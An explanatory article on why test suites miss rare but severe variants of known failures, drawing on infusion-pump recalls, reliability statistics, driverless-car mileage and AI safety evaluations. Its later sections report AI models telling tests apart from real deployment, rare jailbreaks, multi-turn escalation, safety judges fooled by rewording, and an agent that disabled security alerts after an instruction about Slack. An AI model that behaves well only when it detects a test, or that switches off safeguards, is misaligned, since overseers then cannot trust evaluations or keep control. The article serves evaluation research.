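# Rare but severe variants of known failures: why test suites miss them

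## What is a rare but severe variant, and how can a test suite miss it?

Companies that make medical devices, software or AI models test them before release, and they base many of the tests on how similar products have failed before. A rare but severe variant is a form of one of these known failures that occurs rarely but does much more harm than the ordinary forms. A developer can test for the known failure, see every test pass, and still release a product that fails in the more harmful way.

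Engineers call a recognised way of going wrong a *failure mode*. The US Department of Energy's glossary entry *Failure Mode* gives the example of a motor-driven pump that fails to run, which may happen because its shaft has seized or because a circuit breaker is faulty. A *variant* is one form of a failure mode, distinguished from the others by its trigger, which may be a certain input, user or setting, or several conditions at once.

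One real example led Smiths Medical to recall certain software versions of two syringe pumps in 2020 because they could deliver too much or too little of a drug. Wrong delivery is one of the most familiar failures of such a device, but these pumps did it after one specific sequence of events. IVTEAM's *Smiths Medical recalls Medfusion 3500 and 4000 syringe pumps* quotes the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on the sequence, in which someone interrupts a bolus (a dose given all at once) or a loading dose, primes the pump, and restarts the infusion. The FDA warned that the consequences could include death.

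*Severity* means how much harm one occurrence of a failure does, regardless of how often the failure occurs. The US Veterans Health Administration's National Center for Patient Safety, for example, has hospital staff rate severity and probability on separate scales.

### The leap-day pump

An invented case involving an infusion pump makes the other terms easier to understand. The FDA's 2014 guidance for manufacturers describes an infusion pump as a device that moves fluids into a patient in a controlled manner. It includes a real-time clock among the key elements of a pump's software and "infusion delivery error" among the hazards, which means the right drug is delivered at the wrong time or in the wrong dose or volume.

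Suppose a nurse enters a volume and a finishing time, and the pump calculates its rate by dividing the volume by the hours until then. The maker knows that the software can miscount those hours when an infusion crosses a calendar boundary. An earlier version lost a few minutes at midnight on the last day of the month, which made infusions run slightly fast. The maker now tests infusions that cross a month end and a year end, and they pass, but nobody tests one that crosses 29 February.

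The software numbers the days of the year from a table in which February always has 28 days, so 28 February is day 59 and 1 March is day 60. In a leap year, a nurse sets 240 millilitres to run from 8 p.m. on 28 February to 8 p.m. on 1 March. This is 48 hours, so the rate should be 5 millilitres an hour. The software counts one day, or 24 hours, and runs the pump at 10 millilitres an hour. If the bag contains a strong opioid, double the intended rate could stop the patient's breathing.

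The maker's *evaluation suite* is the set of tests it runs before release and the rules for judging each result. One test might run from 8 p.m. on 31 March to 8 p.m. on 1 April, with an expected duration of 24 hours. The leap-day infusion is a *coverage gap*, a variant that can occur in use but that the suite leaves out, runs too seldom, or fails to recognise.

Two kinds of test could catch what the suite misses. A *screening test* checks many cases with little effort and tolerates some errors. Here the maker could feed the date routine every pair of start and finish dates over several years and flag each answer that differs from a standard calendar program's. Some flags would be *false alarms*, reports of a failure where there is none, perhaps because the two programs treat the change to summer time differently. A *confirmatory test* takes much more effort and checks whether one suspected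 failure is real. The maker could set a pump's clock to 28 February of a leap year, program the 48-hour infusion, and weigh the fluid as it comes out.

Real pumps have had calendar faults too. Animas recalled its OneTouch Ping insulin pump in March 2012 because the pump did not save changes to the time or date if the user made them on 29 February. According to the FDA data in *Recall of Device Recall OneTouch(R) Ping(R) Insulin Pump glucose management system*, an entry in the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists' recall database, the recall was Class 2, the middle of three risk classes. The data include no report of injury. diaTribe's *Animas Identifies Software Problem that Affects OneTouch Ping Pump's Time/Date Settings* told patients to fix the problem by correcting the clock in the setup menu. This variant was rare, but neither account shows that it was severe.

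### Three ways to miss it

Four things must happen in turn for a test to expose a software fault, according to a list that *ChatGPT and Software Testing Education* (2023) takes from the testing specialists Ammann and Offutt. The test must reach the faulty line of code, the line must put the program into a wrong state, the wrong state must carry through to the final result, and the tester must be able to observe the part of the result that is wrong. If any of these steps fails, the test passes despite the fault.

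The simplest way to miss a variant is to have no test for it. The gap can be hard to notice because the month-end test runs the same line of code that fails on leap day. The test passes because the table that line looks up is correct for March, so a line-coverage report would show the faulty line as covered.

*Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark* (Abou Assi, Trad and colleagues, 2018) gives a small example of the same problem, using a program that should return the median of three numbers. One line picks the second number where it should pick the first. The inputs 3, 3 and 5 run the bad line and still give the correct answer, because the first two numbers are equal. The inputs 2, 1 and 3 give 1 when the median is 2. Only one of the program's six tests fails. A developer who follows the common practice of trimming the suite to the smallest set that still runs every line has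 an even chance of removing that test.

The same researchers then examined 395 real defects that programmers had already found and repaired. For every failing test, they counted about 38 that ran the defective code and put the program into a wrong state, but passed because later steps erased the error. The outputs were correct, so the checks were right to pass them. This would happen on the invented pump if the ward had capped the rate at 5 millilitres an hour. The software would still get the interval wrong, but the patient would get the right dose. A leap-day test under that cap exercises the fault without the combination of conditions that causes harm, so the suite still lacks the dangerous variant. The ratio can't be assumed to hold for defects that nobody has found yet, but it is a good reason to doubt that code works just because tests have run it.

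No test suite can cover every condition, so developers let some conditions stand in for others. The FDA allows pump makers to test only some configurations of a pump if they explain why the results apply to the rest. The leap-day gap arises because developers test month end in place of every calendar boundary without examining whether the results carry over.

For AI models, a test can be a poor stand-in for real use. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish tests from real deployment, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. If a model behaves badly only when nothing suggests a test, a suite of recognisable tests will miss the variant, however many topics it covers.

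A suite can also contain the right test but run it too few times. The day-table error appears on every run, so one well-chosen leap-day test would catch it. But if the pump miscounted only when a nurse changed the program within a few thousandths of a second of midnight on 29 February, ten leap-day runs would very probably all pass.

Language models are more like this second pump, because they can answer the same question differently each time. The *elicitation probability* of a query is the chance that a single answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. If that chance is one in a million, a thousand attempts will usually turn up nothing. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* describes a jailbreak, a prompt meant to get round a model's safeguards, that looks useless after thousands of attempts in an evaluation but works after perhaps a million in deployment.

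A test can also trigger the failure and still pass. Suppose the pump maker does run the 48-hour infusion across 29 February, and the test passes if all 240 millilitres are delivered without an alarm. The pump delivers them at double the intended rate and finishes a day early, but the test passes because it checks only the volume and the alarm.

Testers call the part of a test that decides between pass and fail an oracle, and it can be wrong. *From Runnable to Verifiable* (2026) audited 30 cases in which a script was supposed to demonstrate a known security hole and print a message if it succeeded. The audit also ran each script on a repaired version of the program and counted a signal as genuine only if the repair removed it. The scripts' own checks missed 4 of the 10 genuine signals. Some programs crashed, as they should have, but the script printed "not triggered". In another case the attack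 worked, but the check looked for a marker file that did not exist. Of the 17 successes the scripts reported, 11 also appeared on the repaired version and so were false. With only 10 genuine cases, the miss rate is very uncertain (the 95% interval for the share caught runs from about 31% to 83%), but the crashes reported as "not triggered" show that such misses happen.

AI developers often use another language model to label each answer safe or harmful. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested four such judges on 100 answers, half of them harmful. The judges labeled between 2% and 50% of the harmful answers safe. The researchers then had a model rewrite the answers as stories, and human annotators gave the new versions the same labels as before. One judge's miss rate rose from 12% to 36%, or from 6 to 18 of the 50 harmful answers. The sample is small and the judges are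 no longer new. Still, *Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven automated judges on Chinese-language answers to disguised harmful requests and found that none was best at both catching unsafe answers and avoiding false alarms.

The fix depends on which of these went wrong. Running the month-end test more often will never cover leap day, and even a thousand leap-day runs won't help if the test checks only the total volume.

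### Failures nobody had imagined

Now suppose the pump's alarm tone happens to match a signal that silences the ventilator's alarm at the next bed. No one on the design team has thought of this possibility, no hazard list includes it, and none of the tests cover anything similar.

The maker could have found the leap-day error by listing calendar boundaries, which it already knew caused trouble. Anyone writing that list would have reached 29 February within a few minutes. For the ventilator, there was no list that could be completed. It is therefore fair to ask a developer why it skipped leap day, but much less clear what to ask it about the alarm tone.

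Whether an error counts as a variant of a known failure or as a new failure mode depends on how broadly one describes the failure mode. If the description is "the software makes mistakes", every bug is a variant of something known, but if it is "the software miscounts across 29 February", the leap-day error is a new failure mode with no history. A workable description falls between these and suggests particular tests, as "wrong intervals across calendar boundaries" does. The maker can't leave this job to a regulator. The FDA's tables of pump hazards include memory leaks, confusing instructions and vermin, but no calendar error. The FDA presents these hazards as examples and tells each manufacturer to look for others.

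### Why rarity does not make a failure unimportant

A failure in 1 of 100,000 uses is easy to dismiss. Over a billion uses it happens about 10,000 times.

Anthropic contrasts evaluations of thousands of examples with deployed models that might process billions of queries a day. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week. If each of them asked one question a week, a failure in 1 of 100,000 answers would occur about 7,000 times a week. The harm would depend on severity, from a nuisance if those answers misspelt names to a disaster if they encouraged suicidal users.

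For some products, a failure's low frequency is reason enough to disregard it. A device used 500 times a year would fail this way about once in 200 years.

An average failure rate can also hide when failures happen. Leap day is only one day in 1,461, but it is the same day for every pump, so a leap-day fault can affect them all at once. Some older Animas insulin pumps had a similar date fault. Their internal calendar ended on 31 December 2015, and all of them would have stopped working the next morning with a service alarm on the display. Animas began a recall in December 2012, three years before that date. RegDataLab's *Z-0836-2013 Class III Terminated*, which reproduces the FDA's recall data, lists 37,998 pumps. If nobody had noticed the fault, it would have caused no failures until it stopped all the pumps at once.

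### Four questions for judging a case

Four questions help check the claim, easily made after an accident, that a better test would have caught the fault.

1. Was the failure mode already known?
2. Did the tests leave this variant out?
3. Was the variant rare when the developer designed the tests?
4. Did the omission contribute to the harm?

A failure counts as known only if someone knew about it before the release, though that knowledge may be outside the company, in recall databases, published papers or complaints about a competitor's product. Showing that the tests left out the variant requires evidence about the tests themselves. An accident alone isn't enough, because the developer may have tested the variant too few times or misread the result, which are also coverage gaps but different mistakes. The developer may also have seen the failure and released the product anyway, in which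 case the fault lies with the decision to release it.

Rarity must be judged by the conditions when the developer wrote the tests, because use can change later. If a hospital starts running two-day infusions on a pump designed for two-hour ones, for example, an unlikely combination becomes routine. A missing test contributed to the harm only if it would probably have exposed the failure and the developer would probably have acted on the result. If the nurse at the leap-day pump had also typed in the wrong concentration, the missing test might account for part of the overdose or none of it.

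In real cases, the four questions seldom all have clear answers. Wrong delivery was a known failure mode for the Smiths Medical syringe pumps, since the FDA had named over-delivery and under-delivery in guidance six years before the recall. The fault was triggered by a specific sequence, but that sequence isn't necessarily rare on a busy ward. The recall notice doesn't establish what the company had tested. The OneTouch Ping fault could appear on only one day in four years, but no injury was reported, so there is no known harm that a missing test could have contributed to.

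## What does a run of passed tests prove about a rare failure?

Suppose a product fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and a developer runs n tests that behave like independent uses. All n tests pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If the failure occurs in 1 of 100,000 uses, a thousand tests have about a 1% chance of showing it. A developer who wants a 95% chance needs about 300,000 tests.

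The same formula can be used to find the highest failure rate that would not make n passes in a row surprising. By the usual convention, a result is surprising if it would happen less than 5% of the time, so the limit is where (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate when n independent tests produce no failures, and statisticians call it the *rule of three*.

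| Tests, all passed | Chance of showing a 1-in-100,000 failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 1 in 333 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 1 in 3,333 |
| 100,000 | 63% | 1 in 33,333 |
| 300,000 | 95% | 1 in 100,000 |

The 95% means that if the true failure rate were above 3/n, at least 95% of runs of n tests would have shown a failure. It isn't the probability that the rate is below 3/n, which also depends on what the developer knew about the product before testing it.

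### What changes when someone names the variant

Suppose the maker of the leap-day pump picks 365 dates at random from a four-year calendar and runs an infusion across each one. One date in 1,461 is 29 February, so the suite has about a 22% chance of including it. For a 95% chance, the maker would need about 4,400 dates. If someone knows to test 29 February, one test is enough, because the error appears every time on that date.

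A variant that fails only some of the time takes a few more tests to catch. Imagine a chatbot that sometimes gives the wrong drug dose when a parent states a child's weight in pounds. Parents do this in 1 of 10,000 conversations, and the chatbot gets the dose wrong in half of those, for an overall failure rate of 1 in 20,000. Random testing would need about 60,000 conversations for a 95% chance of catching the failure. Ten tests that all give the weight in pounds have a 99.9% chance (1 − 0.5¹⁰) of catching it.

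The overall failure rate is how often the variant arises multiplied by how often the product fails when it does. Naming the variant lets the developer test it directly, but this removes only the first factor. If the chatbot got the dose wrong in 1 of 100 such conversations instead of half, ten targeted tests would have less than a 10% chance of catching the error, and the developer would need about 300 for a 95% chance.

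Passing a targeted test is also stronger evidence about the variant than passing a random one. If all ten tests pass, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate within the variant is 26% (3/n is slightly too high for so few tests). Since the variant arises in 1 of 10,000 conversations, the corresponding bound on wrong doses it causes is about 1 in 39,000 conversations. Random testing would need more than 115,000 passes to reach the same bound. But the ten passes are no evidence about parents who give the weight in stones, and the calculation works only if the developer knows how often pounds come up. Random tests put a weak limit on the rate of every failure, including those nobody has listed.

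Each targeted test usually costs more, and someone has to think of the variant first. Anthropic's forecasting method instead extrapolates from the queries most likely to fail.

### Where the assumptions break

A thousand rewordings of one question to a chatbot give less evidence than a thousand independent tests, because they share whatever makes that question easy or hard. If the tests fall into 50 groups whose members always pass or fail together, they count as only 50 tests, and the upper bound on the failure rate when all of them pass is 6% instead of 0.3%.

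The tests must also resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that software's reliability depends on its environment, and that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another. If a variant appears in the tests a tenth as often as in use, the bound on its failure rate in use rises from 3/n to 30/n. If the tests never include the variant, they put no bound on that rate. They also put no bound on the rate of any behavior that an AI model shows only when it doesn't detect a test.

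The upper bound also depends on the check that decides whether a test passed. If the check recognises only a share s of the failures that occur, the bound rises from 3/n to 3/(s × n). At the miss rate of the exploit scripts in *From Runnable to Verifiable* (4 in 10), s is 0.6 and the bound would be 5/n.

The formula also assumes that the product stays the same. A repair can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to regain confidence except to run the repaired software for a long time without a failure. A company that updates its product every month therefore has to restart its count of passed tests each time, unless it can show that the update couldn't have affected the failure in question.

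### A million years of testing

Some products have to be so reliable that testing can't come close to proving it. Rules for civil aircraft call for fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini note that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, calculates how long it would take to test for a similar requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a 10-hour mission. A system that just meets it runs for about 10 billion hours on average before it fails. Testers running one copy would wait 1,141,550 years on average for a single failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, it would still take 114 years, and these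 systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten. Showing with 95% confidence that a system meets the requirement would take a run without failures three times as long as the average wait for one failure.

Reaching a very low failure rate can still take impractically long when developers repair each bug as it appears and project the trend. Butler and Finelli made this projection for a program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to below 0.001 after the sixth. If the trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Bugs that cause frequent failures show up early, so the remaining bugs are those that rarely cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

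Littlewood and Strigini also calculated the odds of future failure-free operation for an observer who starts with no useful knowledge of the product. Under their assumptions, software that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without failing, and about a 0.1% chance of running another million. For even odds of a billion failure-free hours, the observer would first have to watch the software run for a billion hours without failing.

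Testing can still work for some very reliable systems. Butler and Finelli's figure of a million years assumes ten inputs a second, as in flight control. If a system received one input a month and testers could check each in a tenth of a second, 16 days would be enough. Butler and Finelli set this case aside because such systems are not usually real-time systems, but the pump's date calculation is closer to this case, since the pump needs one answer per infusion and a computer can check thousands in a second.

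### Test miles for driverless cars

Cars don't need to be nearly as reliable as aircraft, but proving their safety by driving them would still take years. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, uses the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no more deadly, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death, the same figure the rule of three gives. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years.

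That assumes no deaths. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, a test of about 5 billion miles would have only a 50% chance of demonstrating the difference with 95% confidence. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 11 billion miles, or roughly 500 years for the same fleet.

Counting crashes instead of deaths would make the test practical, but it could miss a rare but severe variant. Bishop (2016) proposed this in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a post to a system safety mailing list, because seat belts and air bags will still stop most crashes from becoming fatal. He estimated from RAND's graph that about a million miles would then be enough, which 100 cars could cover in a year by driving 10,000 miles each. Kalra and Paddock's own figure for reported crashes is 1.6 million miles. Bishop's argument assumes that driverless cars have the same mix of minor and deadly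 crashes as human drivers. A car that almost never crashes, but fails to brake for a certain kind of obstacle at full speed, could have an excellent crash record and still be deadly.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has driven about as far as RAND's lower bound. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, with 82% fewer crashes causing injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. Crashes causing serious injuries or deaths were 95% lower, or about 55 fewer. These are the company's own figures, but they leave little doubt that this much driving is enough to measure fairly common harms.

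The rate of deaths alone is much harder to measure. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes federal data that include one death between June 2025 and May 2026, of a motorcyclist who hit a Waymo from behind and was then struck by another car. This death counts regardless of fault because RAND's human rate includes every road death. Even if it were the only death in all 271.3 million miles, the 95% upper bound would be about 1.7 deaths per 100 million miles, which is above the human rate RAND used. Waymo's cars may well be much safer than that, but their mileage alone isn't enough to prove it. Waymo also drove these miles in service, so nobody could have used them to decide whether to release the cars.

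### What other evidence can add

So far we have assumed no knowledge of the product's inner workings, but engineers usually know something about them. They may have built similar products before, or kept the design simple enough to analyse. How much of the missing evidence can this knowledge replace?

Littlewood and Strigini considered software that must have an even chance of running a million hours without failing and has just passed a 1,000-hour test. To conclude that it meets the requirement, an observer must have given it nearly an even chance before the test. In one of their examples, the observer initially gives the software a 46% chance of lasting a million hours. The test barely raises that estimate, so nearly all the confidence has to come from something other than the test.

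A good track record provides less assurance than one might hope. If a company's method has succeeded in ten out of ten projects and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the next project an 11 in 12 chance of success. A 1 in 12 chance of failure is far too high for an aircraft. Mathematical proofs can provide stronger assurance, but they apply to a formal description of the product. If a pump is specified on the assumption that February always has 28 days, a proof would show that the software meets the specification, even though its dates will be wrong in leap years.

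Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the majority decide. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two will fail together about three times in a trillion. Butler and Finelli objected that nobody can confirm this independence without the impossibly long tests that the design was meant to avoid. They also described an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than there would be if the versions failed independently. Some inputs are hard for everyone, so three teams could easily all make the same mistake, such as forgetting 29 February.

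Doubt about a safety claim can also raise the estimated chance of failure well above the claimed rate. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) starts from the view that a safety claim is rarely certain. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that a pump fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 infusions. In the worst case, if the expert is wrong, the pump fails every time, so a cautious buyer should put the chance of failure on the next infusion at just over 1%.

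Relying less on the software often makes more sense. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear industry guidelines under which nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so the plant also needs separate safety mechanisms. A pump maker could likewise add a simple limiter that stops a dangerous flow rate whatever the date calculation produces. The limiter still needs testing, but it has far fewer ways to fail.

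None of this sets one limit for all products. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, rejected the common reading that they had set fixed numerical limits two decades earlier. They wrote that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so it mattered more whether the test equipment and the pass-or-fail check could be trusted.

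The pump maker's screening test doesn't need the rule of three, because a four-year calendar contains only about a million pairs of start and finish dates and a computer can check them all. But the test's result is still only as reliable as the calendar program that supplies the expected answers.

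## Why do test suites concentrate on expected failures and their common forms?

A single test exposes the fault once someone at the pump company thinks of 29 February, but thinking of it is the hard part. Several ordinary testing habits lead people away from such cases, though most of these habits are sensible in themselves.

### Looking where one expects to find something

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule and asked them to work out the rule by proposing other triples. Many guessed that the numbers had to go up by two. They tried triples like 8, 10, 12, were told each time that the triple fitted, and announced the wrong rule. The actual rule was any three numbers in increasing order. To discover their mistake, they had to try a triple that broke their own rule, such as 1, 2, 3.

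In *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, Klayman and Ha (1987) called this habit a *positive test strategy*, which means testing cases where one expects the hypothesis to hold. They argued that people who use it aren't necessarily trying to prove themselves right. If a hypothesis is too broad, positive tests soon turn up a case that contradicts it. But if it is too narrow, as in Wason's task, every positive test confirms it, and only a case outside the hypothesis can expose the error.

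The pump maker's hypothesis was too narrow in this way because it covered only ordinary month ends and year ends. Its approach was still reasonable. Klayman and Ha pointed out that positive tests are often the most informative when the thing sought is rare, and faults are rare in most software. A tester who looks where faults have occurred before will usually find more than one who picks dates at random.

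In *Why Software Testing Is Sometimes Ineffective* (1994), Teasley, Leventhal and colleagues looked for the same habit in software testers. They gave people with different amounts of experience a program and its specification, and examined which inputs they tried. The testers favoured positive tests, which in software testing are tests that use input the program is supposed to accept. Experience and a more complete specification reduced this tendency but did not remove it.

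These exercises were short and are three decades old. They also explain only part of the leap-day gap, because 29 February is a valid date. A tester who deliberately tried invalid dates, such as 31 April, could still miss 29 February.

### Writing tests from specifications and past incidents

Most testers work through the specification and write at least one test for each requirement. This is a good way to check that the product does what its designers asked for, but a condition the designers never considered has no requirement and so gets no test.

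Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, argues that more thorough searching can't solve this problem. Given the same list of harms, automated programs now find more ways to make AI models misbehave than human testers do, and at lower cost. But the programs can't detect that the list is incomplete. Gaikwad compares this to cryptography, where for about two decades academics judged systems by the strength of their mathematics. When Ross Anderson surveyed fraud against cash machines in 1993, he traced almost all of it to badly built or installed systems and to criminals who exploited the staff's procedures, rather than to attacks on the mathematics.

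To see whether a similar gap exists in AI testing, Gaikwad took 100 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests in English, and machine-translated them into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. Gaikwad gave all six versions to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model Meta released in 2024, and an even smaller model labeled each answer safe or unsafe. Gaikwad left out 25 requests for copyrighted text because they turned out to measure the model's ability. It could reproduce English song lyrics but couldn't write fluent Yoruba.

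On the remaining 75 requests, the model gave no unsafe answers in English. In the other five languages it gave 35 unsafe answers out of 375 (9.3%), between 5 and 8 in each language. It gave unsafe answers to 24 of the 125 requests that included background text (19%), compared with 11 of the 250 plain requests (4%).

The difference is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. By the rule of three, 75 passes in English are compatible with a failure rate of up to 4%. The other 375 answers come from the same 75 requests, so they give less evidence than 375 independent tests would, and Gaikwad's significance test (p = 0.0013) ignores this. Nobody checked the automatic labels. The highest rate for Yoruba, 24%, is based on six answers that no Yoruba speaker has read.

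Gaikwad partially checked the translations by keeping only those on which two translation programs roughly agreed, and no language's rate changed by more than 2.4 percentage points. Gaikwad also calls the results a lower bound, because other researchers found that safety filters do worse on text fully adapted to local usage than on plain translations. But that doesn't follow if some of the 35 labels are false alarms. The experiment does show that checking for this kind of gap takes little time or computing power, as it ran in about two hours on one laptop.

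A variant can seem unusual simply because of who wrote the tests. A harmful request in Hindi is an unusual variant for a team that works in English, but not for people in Delhi.

Past incidents are the other main source of tests. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, the company often builds a fixed set of tests after it finds a failure mode in a model, then runs them on later models to see whether the failure returns. The same post describes an agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) whose user told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat program. The agent applied this instruction to monitoring notifications too and disabled security alerts.

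An obvious regression test would repeat that instruction and check that the alerts stay on. A model could pass it and still delete an audit log because someone asked it to tidy up a folder. Turning off the alerts and deleting the log would both be forms of the same failure, in which the agent interprets a harmless instruction so broadly that it disables a safeguard. A developer who describes the incident this way will write tests for both, but one who describes it as "the Slack problem" will write only the first. OpenAI acknowledges that some serious failures occur only under conditions that its existing tests don't cover, or are too rare to appear in ordinary use.

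Gaikwad cites research showing that AI incident databases draw mostly on English-language news, so they are less likely to record harms to people in remote or marginalised communities. Tests based on these databases will under-represent the same harms.

### Scores that people can compare

Developers also use tests to compare a model with its predecessor or a competitor's model. For a fair comparison, both models must answer the same questions and be graded by the same rules, which favours fixed questions that are easy to grade. In a 2023 post on evaluating AI systems, Anthropic attributed the wide use of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, to the single accuracy score it produces.

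A single score can hide a severe failure. Suppose two chatbots each answer 1,000 test questions. One is rude in 20 answers and scores 98%. The other gives one answer that talks a suicidal user into an attempt, but it scores 99.9%, so anyone who ranks the chatbots by score will choose it.

Rare variants also do little to help compare models. If one model fails a question once in 10,000 attempts and another fails it once in 1,000, a benchmark that runs it once per model will almost certainly record a pass for both. A question that every model passes doesn't help to rank them, so the designer has a reason to replace it with one that some models fail, even though failing the original question might have far worse consequences.

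An older score of this kind is code coverage, the share of a program's code that its tests run. Adding the leap-day test wouldn't raise coverage, because the month-end test already runs the same line. In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2014), Inozemtseva and Holmes measured how well coverage predicts a suite's ability to find faults. They built 31,000 suites by randomly selecting from the tests of five large Java programs, including a library for calculating dates. They then planted small artificial faults in the programs and counted how many each suite caught.

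Inozemtseva and Holmes found that larger suites covered more code and caught more faults. But among suites with the same number of tests, the correlation between coverage and faults caught was only low to moderate, and stricter measures of coverage did not predict fault detection any better. Much of coverage's apparent value therefore came from the number of tests. The study used artificial faults and random suites, so the exact correlations may not apply to real faults or carefully designed suites. Inozemtseva and Holmes still recommended coverage for finding code that no test runs, but advised against setting it as a target, since developers can reach a target with whichever tests are easiest to write.

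### What AI safety benchmarks test

A benchmark is a published set of tests that anyone can run on different models. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks meant to measure whether AI systems cause harm. They recorded which risks each one covers, how it expresses the amount of risk, and how it connects its scores to real-world harm. They sorted the benchmarks by whether people are aware of the risks covered and whether they understand them, using a scheme named after Donald Rumsfeld.

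| Group | What the benchmarks look for | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | Familiar risks with fixed triggers, such as a set list of jailbreak prompts | 170 (81%) |
| Known unknowns | New forms of risks that researchers already understand | 33 (16%) |
| Unknown knowns | Problems that machine-learning researchers have documented but seldom treat as safety risks | 5 (2%) |
| Unknown unknowns | Behavior that nobody anticipated | 2 (1%) |

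Rare variants of known failures belong mainly in the second row. Some of the 33 benchmarks there alter prompts automatically, or have people attack the model, to find new ways of triggering a known failure. The 170 benchmarks in the first row may also contain unusual variants, but only those an author thought to write down. Yu and colleagues say authors tend to choose prompts that make measurement easy.

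Few of the benchmarks could distinguish a severe variant from a mild one even if they included it. In 166 of the 210 (79%), the main or only measure is the share of answers that pass or fail. Just 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those justify their levels by citing earlier research, an industry standard or a company's usage policy. In the other 22, the levels come from the authors' own judgement or a language model's labels, or have no stated justification. Only 72 benchmarks (34%) list the risks they leave out. For the rest, developers have to read the questions to work out what a good score doesn't cover.

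These counts cover only published benchmarks, and companies also run private tests that may be broader. The review weights every benchmark equally, however many teams use it. Assigning benchmarks to rows also takes some judgement. These limitations are unlikely to change the overall pattern, because the count in the first row is five times the count in the second.

Benchmarks for AI agents are newer, and they don't reliably rank models' safety the same way. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 40 of them from 2023 to 2026, then ran twelve models through four and compared the rankings. Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, was 0.10. Four random rankings would average 0.25, so there was no sign of agreement beyond chance.

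Some disagreement is expected because the four benchmarks cover three different kinds of risk, and a model that refuses harmful requests well may still be easy to trick with instructions hidden in a web page. Twelve models may also be too few to detect a modest amount of agreement. Still, the disagreement undermines one reason for keeping tests fixed and simple, which is that their scores let people compare models, because the order on one benchmark may change completely on the next.

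Li and colleagues also found that agent benchmarks concentrate more on external dangers, such as malicious users, than on dangers that arise within the agent. For example, when an agent has worked for so long that its records no longer fit in its memory, it replaces them with a summary, which may omit an instruction such as "confirm before acting". Ignoring an instruction is a familiar failure, but a test that ends after a few steps can't trigger this form of it.

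### One question at a time

Many safety tests send a model a single message and record whether it refuses. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) criticises both the use of a single message and the focus on refusal. It says that a safety evaluation should measure whether a response makes harm more or less likely, and how severe that harm would be. A refusal rate doesn't directly measure either.

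In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan describes Anthropic's example of a model that refuses every question about suicide or self-harm. Such a model could get an excellent score while leaving someone in crisis without support or directions to human help. Anthropic recommends measuring how often a model refuses harmless requests as well as how often it complies with harmful ones.

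Anthropic objects to single-message tests because people often obtain harmful information by escalating gradually, so a model that handles the first message well may go wrong by the fifth. Business Standard describes one of Anthropic's examples, in which a user presents a romance scam as an attempt to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless on its own, and only the whole conversation reveals the intention to target vulnerable people. Anthropic has another AI model play the user and respond to the tested model, which fails if it gives an inappropriate response at any point.

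Some outside evidence suggests that the length of a conversation matters. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), Cisco, which sells AI security products, found that 15 leading models ranked differently in single-message and multi-turn tests. Some models did worse in longer conversations and others did better. Gaikwad cites a multilingual study that found up to 195% more safety failures in long non-English conversations than in single English messages, though that figure combines the effects of language and length. Li and colleagues cite work in which refusal rates shifted by 30–70% once the text a model had to keep track of passed 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

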